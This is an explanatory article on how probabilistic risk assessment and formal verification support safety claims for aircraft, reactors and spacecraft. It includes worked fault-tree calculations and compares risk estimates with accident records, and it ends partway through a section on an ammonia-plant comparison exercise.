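# Formal verification and probabilistic risk assessment as evidence of safety, and their limits

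## What is safety assurance, and what do failure models and proofs contribute to it?

Safety assurance means collecting evidence and using it to argue that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. Engineers do it for aircraft, nuclear reactors, railway signals, medical devices and chemical plants, and regulators rely on it to decide whether a system may enter or remain in service. For ordinary products, much of the evidence can come from use. A kettle manufacturer, for example, can count how many of its kettles catch fire and improve the next model. This approach does not work when a single accident is intolerable and the acceptable rate is tiny, because nobody can wait for enough accidents to estimate the rate.

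Two methods are meant to supply the missing evidence in advance. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) lists accident sequences, models the failures that produce them and computes how likely each sequence is. Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that a mathematical model of a system or program satisfies a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Both methods depend on a description of the system, so they need testing and experience to show that the description is right.

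### How rare is rare enough?

The best-known probability limit for aircraft comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives manufacturers an acceptable way, though not the only one, to show that their systems meet the safety rules for large airplanes. In it, the FAA sorts "failure conditions" (aircraft states caused by failures or mistakes) by the severity of their effects and sets a permitted probability for each class.

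| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
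| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last row means once in a billion flight hours. One airliner flying continuously would need about 114,000 years to accumulate that many hours. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 67 years, and the type would probably be out of service by then. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition, so a manufacturer cannot meet the requirements just by making one part extremely reliable.

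British regulators derived the figure from rough estimates for Concorde in the 1960s. They took severe accidents to happen about once per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such accidents. Analysing every hazard to show that the total stayed under 10⁻⁷ proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most one hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because aircraft designed to them, and to rules that assume parts will fail, have had an acceptable service record. The FAA also states that the values are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

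For reactors, the usual measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year of a reactor's operation that severely damage its core. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces this measure to a 1980 proposal from the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety, made the year after the Three Mile Island accident. In June 1990 the Commission told its staff that a core damage probability below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year appeared to be "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". A hundred reactors exactly at that benchmark would average one such accident a century.

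"Subsidiary" means subordinate to the two health objectives in the Commission's 1986 policy statement. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. A matching objective covers cancer. The statement left out core damage frequency and has not been changed since. The advisory committee found the health objectives impractical as the only routine test of individual plants, so core damage frequency and a measure of large early releases of radioactivity came to be used in their place.

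The benchmark is not a licensing requirement. In 1990 the Commission judged the uncertainties in risk assessments too large to make it one. When the industry set itself a goal ten times stricter for new designs, the Commission praised the goal but declined to base new requirements on it. NRC (1997) says the safety goals define "how safe is safe enough" but do not substitute for regulations. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, is part of what the agency calls a wholesale revision of those regulations. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* counts 17 measures in it, including wider use of risk-informed alternatives to prescriptive requirements.

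The aircraft and reactor figures are not directly comparable, because the aircraft figure covers one failure condition for one hour and the reactor figure covers a whole plant for a year. The Concorde allowance for all catastrophic conditions together was 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, while one core damage accident in 10,000 years is about 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation. The reactor benchmark is therefore roughly ten times tighter per hour than the Concorde allowance, although it looks a hundred thousand times looser than the aircraft figure for a single condition. The outcomes also differ, since a catastrophic condition in an aircraft kills people by definition, whereas a damaged core may stay inside its containment building.

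### A small cooling system and the vocabulary of failure

A simple invented system can illustrate the terms. It uses water to cool a machine that heats up as it runs. It has two identical pumps, either of which can move enough water alone. Engineers call this redundancy, which means having more than one independent way to do the same job. The pipes from the two pumps join into one, which has a single valve that must be open for any water to reach the machine. A temperature sensor on the machine sends its reading to a controller, a small computer running one program. When the reading passes a set limit, the program sends a start command to both pumps, which are idle until then.

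A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm if conditions are unfavourable. Here the hazard is a hot machine with no water flowing. Nobody has been harmed yet, and nobody will be if an operator switches the machine off in time.

The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended, whether it does nothing or does the wrong thing. A failure mode is a particular way of failing. A pump can refuse to start, or it can start and stop ten minutes later. A temperature sensor can go dead, or it can keep sending a plausible reading that is too low. The difference between these two sensor failures matters because a well-written program can notice a missing reading, but a falsely low one looks the same as a correct reading from a cool machine. The FAA calls a failure latent if it stays hidden, as when a standby pump seizes and gives no sign of it until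 the next start command.

A fault is a defect that can cause a failure, such as a worn bearing in a pump or a wrong temperature limit in the program. It can remain in a system for years without causing one. The FAA uses the term "error" for human mistakes, including those in requirements, design or implementation. It does not count an error as a failure, even when the error causes one.

Pumps wear out at a measurable rate, but programs don't wear out, and a design mistake such as a wrong limit is present in every copy of a program from the first day. The FAA reserves its numerical values for hazards it calls "statistically controllable". For design mistakes in complex systems, it points manufacturers to "development assurance", a planned series of checks on requirements, design and implementation that becomes more rigorous as the possible consequences get worse. It also considers it currently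 unfeasible to assign probabilities to flight crew errors.

Reliability is the chance that a part does what its specification requires, under stated conditions and for a stated time. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and a reliable part can make a system unsafe. The FAA's list of possible causes of simultaneous failures includes overtemperature protection devices that disconnect more than one subsystem. The cooling system described above has no such device, but suppose a builder added one to protect the pumps' wiring, and it always cut the power at 70 degrees. The device would be perfectly reliable by its own specification, but if the machine overheated and warmed the room, it would switch off both pumps just when the machine needed them. Conversely, an in-flight entertainment system that breaks down every week is unreliable but endangers no one.

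A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument covers only that use. A case for the cooling system in a ventilated room, with both pumps checked monthly, does not apply to the same hardware in a sealed cabinet that nobody opens.

### Where the evidence comes from

PRA can estimate the rate of an accident that nobody has seen by combining data on smaller events that happen often enough to be counted, such as pumps failing to start and valves sticking. It links these events using event trees, which run forward from an initiating event through the success or failure of each safeguard, and fault trees, which run backward from an unwanted event to the failures that would cause it. According to the NRC history, there was no method for quantifying the safety of the common water-cooled reactors until the Reactor Safety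 Study of 1975. Before then, regulators made pessimistic assumptions about certain hypothetical accidents and used the results as upper bounds on the harm to the public.

The method assumes that the list of sequences is complete enough, that the counts apply to the parts and conditions being assessed, and that the analyst knows which failures are independent of each other. The chance that both pumps fail equals the product of their separate chances only if the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other fails. The FAA warns that independence "may not exist in the practical sense" and asks for separate studies of it. It also counts any set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent as a single failure, so the loss of two pumps that one flood could disable may count as one failure. In 1987, the NRC's advisory committee listed several weaknesses: variable data, doubt about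 whether the data apply, imperfect understanding of the physics, and "inevitable incompleteness". It added that the methods of the day mostly described a plant's design and missed how well people ran it. The committee still thought that regulators would make more consistent decisions with risk assessments than without them, which is a fair claim, but much weaker than saying that the numbers are accurate.

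Formal verification checks whether the design itself is right, a question to which failure rates hardly apply. It starts from a model of the system, a model of its surroundings and a property to prove. For the cooling controller, the property might be that whenever the reading exceeds the limit, the program sends a start command to both pumps within one second. A verification tool then tries to show that this holds for every sequence of readings the model allows. If it does not hold, the tool can usually produce a counterexample, a specific run in which the program violates the property. On a large program, the tool may also run out of time or memory before reaching a result. A successful proof covers cases that no tester thought of, including ones that would occur once in a billion hours. The proof depends on the trusted computing base, which is everything the proof assumes to be correct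 without proving it, such as the processor, the proof checker and the specification. The models must also match reality. If the sensor sticks at 20 degrees while the machine overheats, the program correctly sends no command, and the machine burns even though the theorem remains true.

The remaining source of evidence is to run the system, in trials or in service, and observe it. This can reveal problems that the assumptions of both a failure model and a proof exclude, such as a valve that someone fitted backwards. The FAA notes that engineers have traditionally found design mistakes through exhaustive tests and direct inspection, and it accepts that these may still be enough for simple systems with few functions and few connections to other systems. For complex systems, it considers exhaustive testing either impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system can be in, or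 impractical, because there would be too many tests to run.

Testing that isn't exhaustive is a sample, and a sample supports a claim about the future only if future use resembles the tests. When a manufacturer relies on the service history of similar equipment for a major failure condition, the FAA requires it to identify the differences between the two systems and explain why the old record applies to the new one. For the cooling system, a thousand successful starts in a cool, clean workshop would be good evidence that the pumps work there, but weaker evidence that they would work in a hot, dusty one. The record also has to be long enough to support the claim, and it is almost never long enough for targets like 10⁻⁹ per hour.

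## How does a probabilistic risk assessment turn combinations of failures into a number?

An analyst calculates an accident rate from counts of small failures by working out which combinations of those failures would cause an accident, estimating how likely each combination is, and adding up the estimates. Finding the combinations takes most of the effort, and the arithmetic for a small system fits on one sheet of paper.

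### Origins in missiles and spaceflight

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the fault tree in 1962 to study the launch controls of Minuteman, an American nuclear missile. The Minuteman analysis needed only three trees, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002).

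Early in the Apollo programme, NASA obtained an unacceptably low estimate of the chance of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them back, and it stopped making such calculations. It relied instead on methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail and the consequences, without combining them into a probability for the mission. In a later guide to PRA, NASA describes the Apollo estimates as "suspect" as well as low, so it may have been right to distrust them. NASA returned to PRA only after the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986.

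The nuclear industry began using the method earlier. The Reactor Safety Study applied it to power plants in 1975, and use of the method spread after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In 1981 the NRC published the first *Fault Tree Handbook*, which other industries also adopted as their main reference.

### From an initiating event to an event tree

An assessment starts with the outcome the analyst wants to know about. Cross and Youngblood (2018), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications*, a draft from NASA and Idaho National Laboratory, show how this choice determines what the model must include. To estimate how often an oil well will get out of control, an analyst can stop modeling at the blowout preventer, the stack of valves and rams that seals the well. Estimating how much oil would escape also requires modeling the underwater robots and caps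 that could stop the flow later.

The next step is to list the initiating events, which are disturbances that require a response from equipment or people. A master logic diagram can help by starting with a general challenge, such as a wrong pressure in the well, and dividing it into more specific causes until each cause at the bottom calls for one kind of response. Causes that call for the same response can share an entry in the list. Each initiating event has a frequency, such as twice a year, which may depend on circumstances. For example, tropical storms in the Gulf of Mexico are more likely between June and September, so a rig that drills only in those months needs a higher frequency for being blown off position.

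The analyst then draws an event tree for each initiating event. Cross and Youngblood work through a "kick", a surge of fluid from the rock into the well. If the crew notices it in time, they close a ring-shaped seal around the drill pipe. If the seal fails, they close a set of rams around the pipe, and if those fail too, they use shear rams, which cut through the pipe and seal the well. Each path ends either in a contained well or in one of four kinds of release. Shear rams in working order will still fail if a section of pipe too thick to cut is in the way, which an analyst who looked only at their mechanical reliability would miss.

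For the cooling system from the previous section, suppose that the machine reaches its temperature limit twice a year. The first safeguard is the cooling system itself. If it fails, the second is an operator who can switch the machine off. The event tree therefore has three end states: the machine is cooled, it is hot but switched off in time, or it burns out. The frequency of the last sequence is

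frequency of burn-out = f × P(cooling fails | limit reached) × P(operator fails | limit reached and cooling failed)

where f is the frequency of the initiating event and the vertical bar means "given that". Each probability is conditional on everything that has already happened in the sequence. Suppose the operator fails to act in time on one occasion in ten. The remaining unknown is the chance that the cooling system fails.

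### The fault tree and its minimal cut sets

If nobody has data on the cooling system as a whole, the analyst builds a fault tree for it. The unwanted event at the top is that no water reaches the hot machine. This happens if the valve is shut OR no water reaches the valve. No water reaches the valve only if pump A AND pump B both deliver nothing. A pump delivers nothing if it fails to start OR the controller sends it no command.

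Let V stand for a valve failure, C for a controller failure, and A and B for failures of the two pumps. To keep the example small, C also covers the temperature sensor. In Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false statements, a plus sign means OR and a multiplication dot means AND. The tree then becomes

T = V + (A + C) · (B + C)

Multiplying out the brackets gives A·B + A·C + C·B + C·C. The last term is simply C, because "the controller fails and the controller fails" adds nothing to "the controller fails". The terms A·C and C·B are also redundant, since a controller failure is enough to stop the water whether or not a pump fails as well. This leaves

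T = V + C + A·B

The three terms are the minimal cut sets: {valve}, {controller} and {pump A, pump B}. A designer can use them to find weaknesses before anyone supplies probabilities. If either the valve or the controller fails, the whole system fails, despite its spare pump. The two pumps in the third set are identical, so one shared cause could disable both.

The algebra also prevents a numerical mistake. Suppose each pump fails to start on one demand in a hundred, and the valve and the controller each fail on one demand in ten thousand. Someone who skipped the algebra might give each pump branch a failure probability of 0.0101 (pump or controller), multiply the two branches to get about 0.0001, and add 0.0001 for the valve, for a total of about 0.0002. The correct total is about 0.0003, so this estimate is a third too low. Multiplying treats the branches as independent, but a single controller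 failure stops both pumps.

Fault trees for real systems are too large to analyze by hand, so analysts use software. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, an assessment of the Space Shuttle can contain tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees, and some large fault trees have more than a million minimal cut sets. Programs usually discard sets whose probability is below a cutoff such as 10⁻¹² and estimate how much probability this leaves out.

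### From cut sets to a frequency

Two rules of probability are enough to calculate the total. For an AND gate,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

which simplifies to P(A) × P(B) if the failures are independent. For an OR gate,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction avoids counting twice the cases in which both events happen. When failures are rare, this overlap is tiny, so analysts usually ignore it and add the probabilities of the minimal cut sets:

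P(T) ≈ P(M₁) + P(M₂) + … + P(Mₙ)

Here each M is one minimal cut set. This is the rare-event approximation, which can only overstate the total. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider it accurate enough when the individual failure probabilities are below 0.1.

For the cooling system, the calculation is:

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability on each demand |
|---|---|---|
| Valve | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
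| Controller | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Pump A and pump B | 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Total | | 0.0003 |

The exact probability, accounting for the overlaps, is 0.00029997, so the system fails about three times in every ten thousand demands. The burn-out frequency is 2 × 0.0003 × 0.1 = 0.00006 per year, or about once in 17,000 years.

This last step assumes that the operator is equally likely to fail whatever went wrong with the cooling. Suppose instead that every controller failure is caused by a sensor that reads too low, and that the operator relies on the same reading. The operator would think the machine was cool and leave it running, so the probability of operator failure after a controller failure would be 1. The burn-out frequency would be 2 × (0.0002 × 0.1 + 0.0001 × 1) = 0.00024 per year, four times the first answer. Analysts catch such links by extending the fault trees until any part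 that two safeguards share appears in both trees.

A full assessment repeats the calculation for every initiating event, such as a power cut or a burst pipe, and adds the frequencies of all sequences that lead to the same end state.

### Where the inputs come from

Some inputs are probabilities of failure on demand, such as the chance that a relief valve does not lift when the pressure gets too high. Others are calculated from a failure rate per hour, λ. If a part must run for t hours, its chance of failing in that time is 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt when the result is small. This formula assumes a constant failure rate, which means the part does not age and its maker has already removed units with early defects.

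The failure probability of a standby part such as a cooling pump also depends on how often it is tested, because its failures can be latent. If λ is the failure rate and T is the time between tests, the average probability that the part is broken is about ½λT. For pumps tested monthly, a probability of 0.01 corresponds to a failure rate of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Testing only every three months would raise the probability for each pump to 0.03. The pair would then contribute 0.0009, and the total for the system would rise from 0.0003 to 0.0011, making it almost four times as likely to fail.

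The best source for a failure rate is the record of the same part in the same kind of use. Stamatelatos and colleagues rank records of similar parts next, followed by laboratory tests, suppliers' data and, last, general reliability handbooks. A database entry must also match the fault tree in failure mode and equipment. If the database counts a pump's power supply as part of the pump and the fault tree lists it separately, the analyst will count some failures twice. Uncertainty about whether the data apply is often much larger than their statistical error.

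Sample data from a Space Shuttle assessment show how little evidence can support a failure rate. The table records no failures and no hours of exposure for a burst disk, a part that should rupture when the pressure gets too high, yet it gives a failure rate of 2.55 × 10⁻⁵. It lists the same rate for failing to burst, for leaking outwards, and for leaking inwards or bursting too early. The analysts drew their figures from historical data and expert judgement, and this one looks like a general-purpose estimate, because it would be surprising if three such different failures had the same rate.

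Human reliability analysis estimates the probability of human error, usually for each action. Databases of human error often do not match the task, so analysts ask experts. To avoid wasting effort, an analyst can start with a deliberately high probability and check whether it greatly changes the result. If the operator of the cooled machine always failed to act, the burn-out frequency would rise tenfold, from 0.00006 to 0.0006 per year, so the operator's error probability deserves closer study.

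### Carrying the uncertainty through

Because the inputs are uncertain, a careful analyst replaces each one with a range of possible values, usually described by a lognormal distribution. This distribution treats three times the median and one third of the median as equally plausible. Dividing the median by an "error factor" gives the lower bound (the 5th percentile), and multiplying by it gives the upper bound (the 95th percentile). The burst disk has an error factor of 15, so its upper bound is 225 times its lower bound.

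In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value for every input from its range, calculates the total, and repeats this perhaps ten thousand times. The results form a distribution for the total. When two parts rely on the same data, they should get the same random value in each round, since any error in the data affects both.

Uncertainty about the pump probability raises the average chance that both pumps fail, even when the average pump probability stays the same. A calculation that uses a single figure leaves this out. Suppose the pump probability has an average of 0.01 and an error factor of 5. The average chance that both pumps fail is then about 0.00026, compared with 0.0001 if the probability is known to be exactly 0.01, and the average for the whole system rises from 0.0003 to about 0.00046. The average rises because the calculation squares the pump probability, so the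 high values add more than the low values take away.

### What the ranking tells a designer

Importance measures show how much each part matters to the total. The Fussell-Vesely importance of a part is the share of the total that comes from minimal cut sets containing it:

FV(part) = sum of P(M) over the cut sets that contain the part / P(T)

Two other measures come from repeating the calculation with one part's failure probability changed. Risk reduction worth shows how far the total would fall if the part never failed, and risk achievement worth shows how far it would rise if the part were certain to fail.

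| Part | Probability of failure on demand | Fussell-Vesely importance | Total if the part never failed | Total if the part had already failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | 0.0001 | 1/3 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| Controller | 0.0001 | 1/3 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| Each pump | 0.01 | 1/3 | 0.0002 | 0.0102 |

The Fussell-Vesely values are equal, even though a pump is a hundred times more likely to fail than the valve. (They add up to more than 1 because both pumps belong to the same cut set.) Making both pumps ten times more reliable would reduce the total only to 0.000201, and adding a third pump of the original quality would do the same. No amount of spending on pumps could bring the total below 0.0002, because the valve and the controller could still fail. A second valve beside the first would reduce the total by almost exactly as much as the better pumps, and might be cheaper.

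The last column is more useful to the people who run the system. If someone leaves the valve shut after maintenance, the cooling will certainly fail, so it is worth checking that the valve is open. With one pump out for repair, the chance of failure on each demand is 34 times higher than usual. The owner may accept that for a day but not for six months, and operators use importance measures to set such time limits.

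According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, fewer than 20 percent of the basic events in many past analyses accounted for more than 90 percent of the total, and the importances fell into groups that differed by factors of ten or more. In such cases, the ranking can remain reliable even when poor data make the total unreliable. The ranking is less reliable in the cooling example, where three cut sets are tied and a small change in one input would change which ranks first. The handbook also reports that using these rankings has cut spending on tests, maintenance and other resources by up to 40 percent without raising the calculated probability of failure, though this doesn't show how the cuts affected actual accidents.

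### Can software have a failure probability?

The controller's figure of 0.0001 is harder to defend than the figures for the pumps, because the controller contains a program, and a program that fails under certain exact conditions will fail every time they recur. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), a committee report on the computers then replacing older reactor controls, describes three options for an analyst.

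One option is to estimate the program's probability of failure from the best available data and from random tests. Another is to assume either that the program never fails or that it always does. Many analysts leave software out of the fault tree, which amounts to assuming that it never fails. In the cooling example, this would keep the total at 0.0003. Assuming that the program always fails would raise the total to 1 and force the designer to add a way of starting the pumps without it, such as a thermal switch. The remaining option is to give up PRA, which the committee considered impractical.

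The committee preferred an estimate. If tests and quality checks on the cooling program supported an upper bound of 0.001, for example, the total would be at most about 0.0013, and the program would be the largest contributor. This is useful to know even if the bound is rough. The committee agreed that a PRA should include software failures, though it acknowledged controversy over whether anyone can measure their probability accurately. It also concluded that assigning these probabilities is not substantially different from handling other rare events. One member, the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, did not agree with that conclusion.

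Safety standards are split too. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, note that the aviation software standard DO-178C does not allow engineers to derive failure rates from how rigorously a program was developed, while IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, accepts statistical methods for software. They side with the aviation standard, mainly objecting that many software reliability models treat each run of a program like a coin toss, with the same chance of success every time. In one of their examples, a program works perfectly 65,535 times, giving its users great confidence, and then fails on the next run because a counter overflows. Similarly, a program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016 and run correctly for 35,040 hours before failing on the next leap day.

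Bev Littlewood, who has worked on software reliability since the 1970s, had already debated the question with Tudor on a mailing list. Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, argued that the main uncertainty lies in how software interacts with the world. The program may be entirely predictable, but nobody knows when it will receive an input that it handles wrongly. To settle the terminology, Littlewood suggested speaking of the reliability of a "(software, environment) pair". Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied to Daniels and Tudor that their examples don't meet the conditions for using the coin-toss model.

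Littlewood and Ladkin have the stronger argument that it makes sense to talk about the chance that the next demand will trigger a defect, just as it does to talk about the chance that a pump will not start. But the counter and the leap day remain a serious practical problem, because an engineer who does not know about the defect cannot tell that the model's conditions do not hold. The estimate is easier to trust for a program that restarts from the same state before each demand than for one that runs for years and accumulates old data.

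An existing PRA can help testers by describing the conditions a system will face. In an experiment that researchers presented to an NRC subcommittee, the test cases for a control system at Idaho's Advanced Test Reactor came from accident scenarios in a risk assessment, so that the tests would resemble real demands. The subcommittee was more sceptical of a second proposal, to have experts help convert a program's estimated defect density into a failure rate. It was concerned that the experts could be biased and that the conversion would be difficult.

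Years after the 1997 report, the NRC still found no consensus on how to quantify the reliability of digital systems, and operating data have not settled the question since. In *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) searched 1,580 reports of safety-significant events at American reactors from 2016 to 2023 and found 43 involving digital systems, 20 of them related to software. A broader industry database yielded 636 events since 1997, including 178 related to software, but 109 of those had no known cause. Neither source consistently records how many devices were in use, how many hours they ran, or how often the plant needed them to act, so analysts cannot use these counts to calculate how often software fails.

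## How well have risk assessments predicted accidents?

A nuclear plant might run for 60 years, which is too short to confirm or refute an estimate of one core melt in 20,000 years. Researchers can still test risk assessment by pooling the histories of many plants, studying a machine whose failures are frequent enough to count, or asking several teams to assess the same plant and comparing their answers.

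### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

Before the Reactor Safety Study, figures for reactor accidents were mostly guesses. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, polled experts and estimated a chance of about one in a million per reactor-year of an accident that could kill 3,400 people. *The Origins of the Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes later attempts to calculate a figure. One contractor, working from sparse operating data, could conclude only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶. The AEC published neither. General Electric claimed that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down during an ordinary disturbance was below one in 400 trillion, while other experts put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

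The AEC expected Norman Rasmussen, the MIT engineer who led the study, to confirm the one-in-a-million figure. His team's 1974 draft instead put the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, and the final report, WASH-1400, put it at about one in 20,000. The largest contributions came from small pipe breaks, human errors and common-cause failures (several parts failing from one shared cause), rather than the sudden large ruptures that regulators had concentrated on. The result surprised Rasmussen, which is some evidence that the fault trees did more than formalize an existing opinion.

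The NRC announced the final report in 1975 with a press release that put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year. After complaints from Congress, it appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated". The study team had exaggerated the danger in some ways, such as by giving no credit to operators who improvise during an accident, as they did in the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant. It had also understated the danger in other ways, because the data were often thin, it could not properly quantify common-cause failures, and some of its statistical methods were wrong. The reviewers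 also doubted its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right and that nobody could measure whether they were.

Operating experience could not settle the matter, because large commercial reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years. The absence of a core melt in that time ruled out, with 95 percent confidence, core-melt rates above about one in 100 per reactor-year, but not lower ones.

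In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review group's findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of the method, mainly to compare designs and rank accident sequences, as the reviewers had recommended.

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a relief valve that had stuck open, which had much the same effect as a small pipe break. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had ranked small leaks and human error among the main contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect these findings. Rasmussen's team had also concluded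 that a core melt would not always be catastrophic, and at Three Mile Island the containment building kept in most of the radioactivity.

The team did not foresee the Three Mile Island accident. It had modelled two plants, neither of them by the manufacturer of the Three Mile Island reactor, and it had no good way to represent operators who make things worse while believing that they are helping. Apostolakis (2003) conceded in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, an otherwise firm defence of the method, that analysts still handled such errors poorly a quarter of a century later. Reading the study as a list of weaknesses would have been better preparation for the accident than reading it for its overall risk estimate.

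### Counting damaged cores

The nuclear industry disputed the Lewis group's verdict when there was still little experience to compare with the estimate. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article named after the study, reports that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American utilities' research body, concluded that the error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly" so. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the contractor Science Applications, judged the study's average most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small, which would seem to make them greatly understated. In 1982 Science Applications found the study's figure too low, and an industry institute replied that the company's new figure was 30 times too high.

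Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, about 5,000 of them in the United States. This allows a rough comparison with Rasmussen's estimate of one in 20,000, although the result depends on which events one counts. The last column of the table gives the chance of seeing at least as many events if his estimate were exactly right and the events were independent.

| What is counted | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many |
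|---|---|---|---|
| US accidents: Three Mile Island | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |
| World accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Reactors damaged in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| The same five, plus partial fuel melts at Fermi 1 (1966) and at two Saint-Laurent reactors (1969 and 1980) | 8 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.001% |

The 0.4 percent exaggerates the evidence against the estimate, because one tsunami led to all three core melts at Fukushima. The last row has the same problem, and it also includes types of reactor that Rasmussen's team didn't study. The team studied light-water reactors, the common type that uses ordinary water. Fermi 1 was an early fast reactor, the Saint-Laurent reactors were cooled by gas, and Chernobyl was not a light-water reactor either. Light-water reactors alone have had two accidents in perhaps 16,000 reactor-years. If the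 true rate were one in 20,000, the chance of at least two accidents in that time would be about one in five.

The record therefore does not refute the estimate for the kind of plant that the team modelled. But the observed rate is 2.5 to 8 times the predicted one in 20,000, depending on how the accidents are counted. The prediction was thus within a factor of ten of the observed rate, though even the lowest count is higher than the NRC's later benchmark of one in 10,000. Operators and regulators changed the plants after each major accident, so these rates describe past reactors better than present ones.

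### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle failed often enough to allow a more direct check. NASA flew it 135 times and lost two vehicles with their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger commission, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from one in 100 per flight, from engineers, to one in 100,000, from managers. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. He also cited the record of earlier rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about one in 24.

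The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39 percent at the engineers' rate. Neither figure is a fair test of PRA, because NASA took it up again only after Challenger.

Apostolakis cites an early risk assessment of the Shuttle whose analysts were 90 percent confident that the chance of losing the vehicle was between one in 230 and one in 76 per flight. The Shuttle program lost two vehicles in 135 flights, or one in 67.5. That rate is just outside the range, but two accidents are too few to show that the range was wrong. At one in 76, two or more losses would have been slightly more likely than not. But the analysts already knew about Challenger, so of the two accidents, only Columbia tested their prediction.

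*Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA, at the end of the shuttle programme, used its latest risk model and 30 years of flight experience to estimate the risk of its earlier flights. According to collectSPACE, NASA put the chance of a catastrophe at one in 9 on each of the first nine flights and one in 10 on each of the next 16, ending with the Challenger accident. These figures imply an average of 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, compared with the one that occurred, and only a 7 percent chance of reaching the Challenger accident without an earlier loss. The estimates depend on knowledge of the Challenger and Columbia accidents, so they don't show that an analyst could have produced them in 1981.

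Cross and Vesely report in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new launch vehicles have generally failed much more often on early flights than probabilistic risk assessments predicted. They attribute the gap to analysts usually modeling a mature vehicle, one whose makers have already found and fixed many of its early problems through testing and flight. An assessment of a new machine may therefore describe the machine as it will be after years of repairs.

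### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Having separate teams assess the same system tests whether their results are consistent, without waiting for an accident. The European Commission's research centre at Ispra, Italy, organised such exercises in the 1980s. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that in an early exercise on system reliability, each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates. The teams were overconfident, much as Lewis and colleagues had found Rasmussen's team to be.

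Lauridsen and colleagues reported on a later exercise, the ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams from six European countries assessed one ammonia storage plant, with refrigerated and pressurised tanks, pipelines and places to unload ships and trucks. They visited the site together, received the same documents and agreed on some assumptions. Six teams calculated yearly frequencies for a shared list of accidents, though not every team covered every accident.

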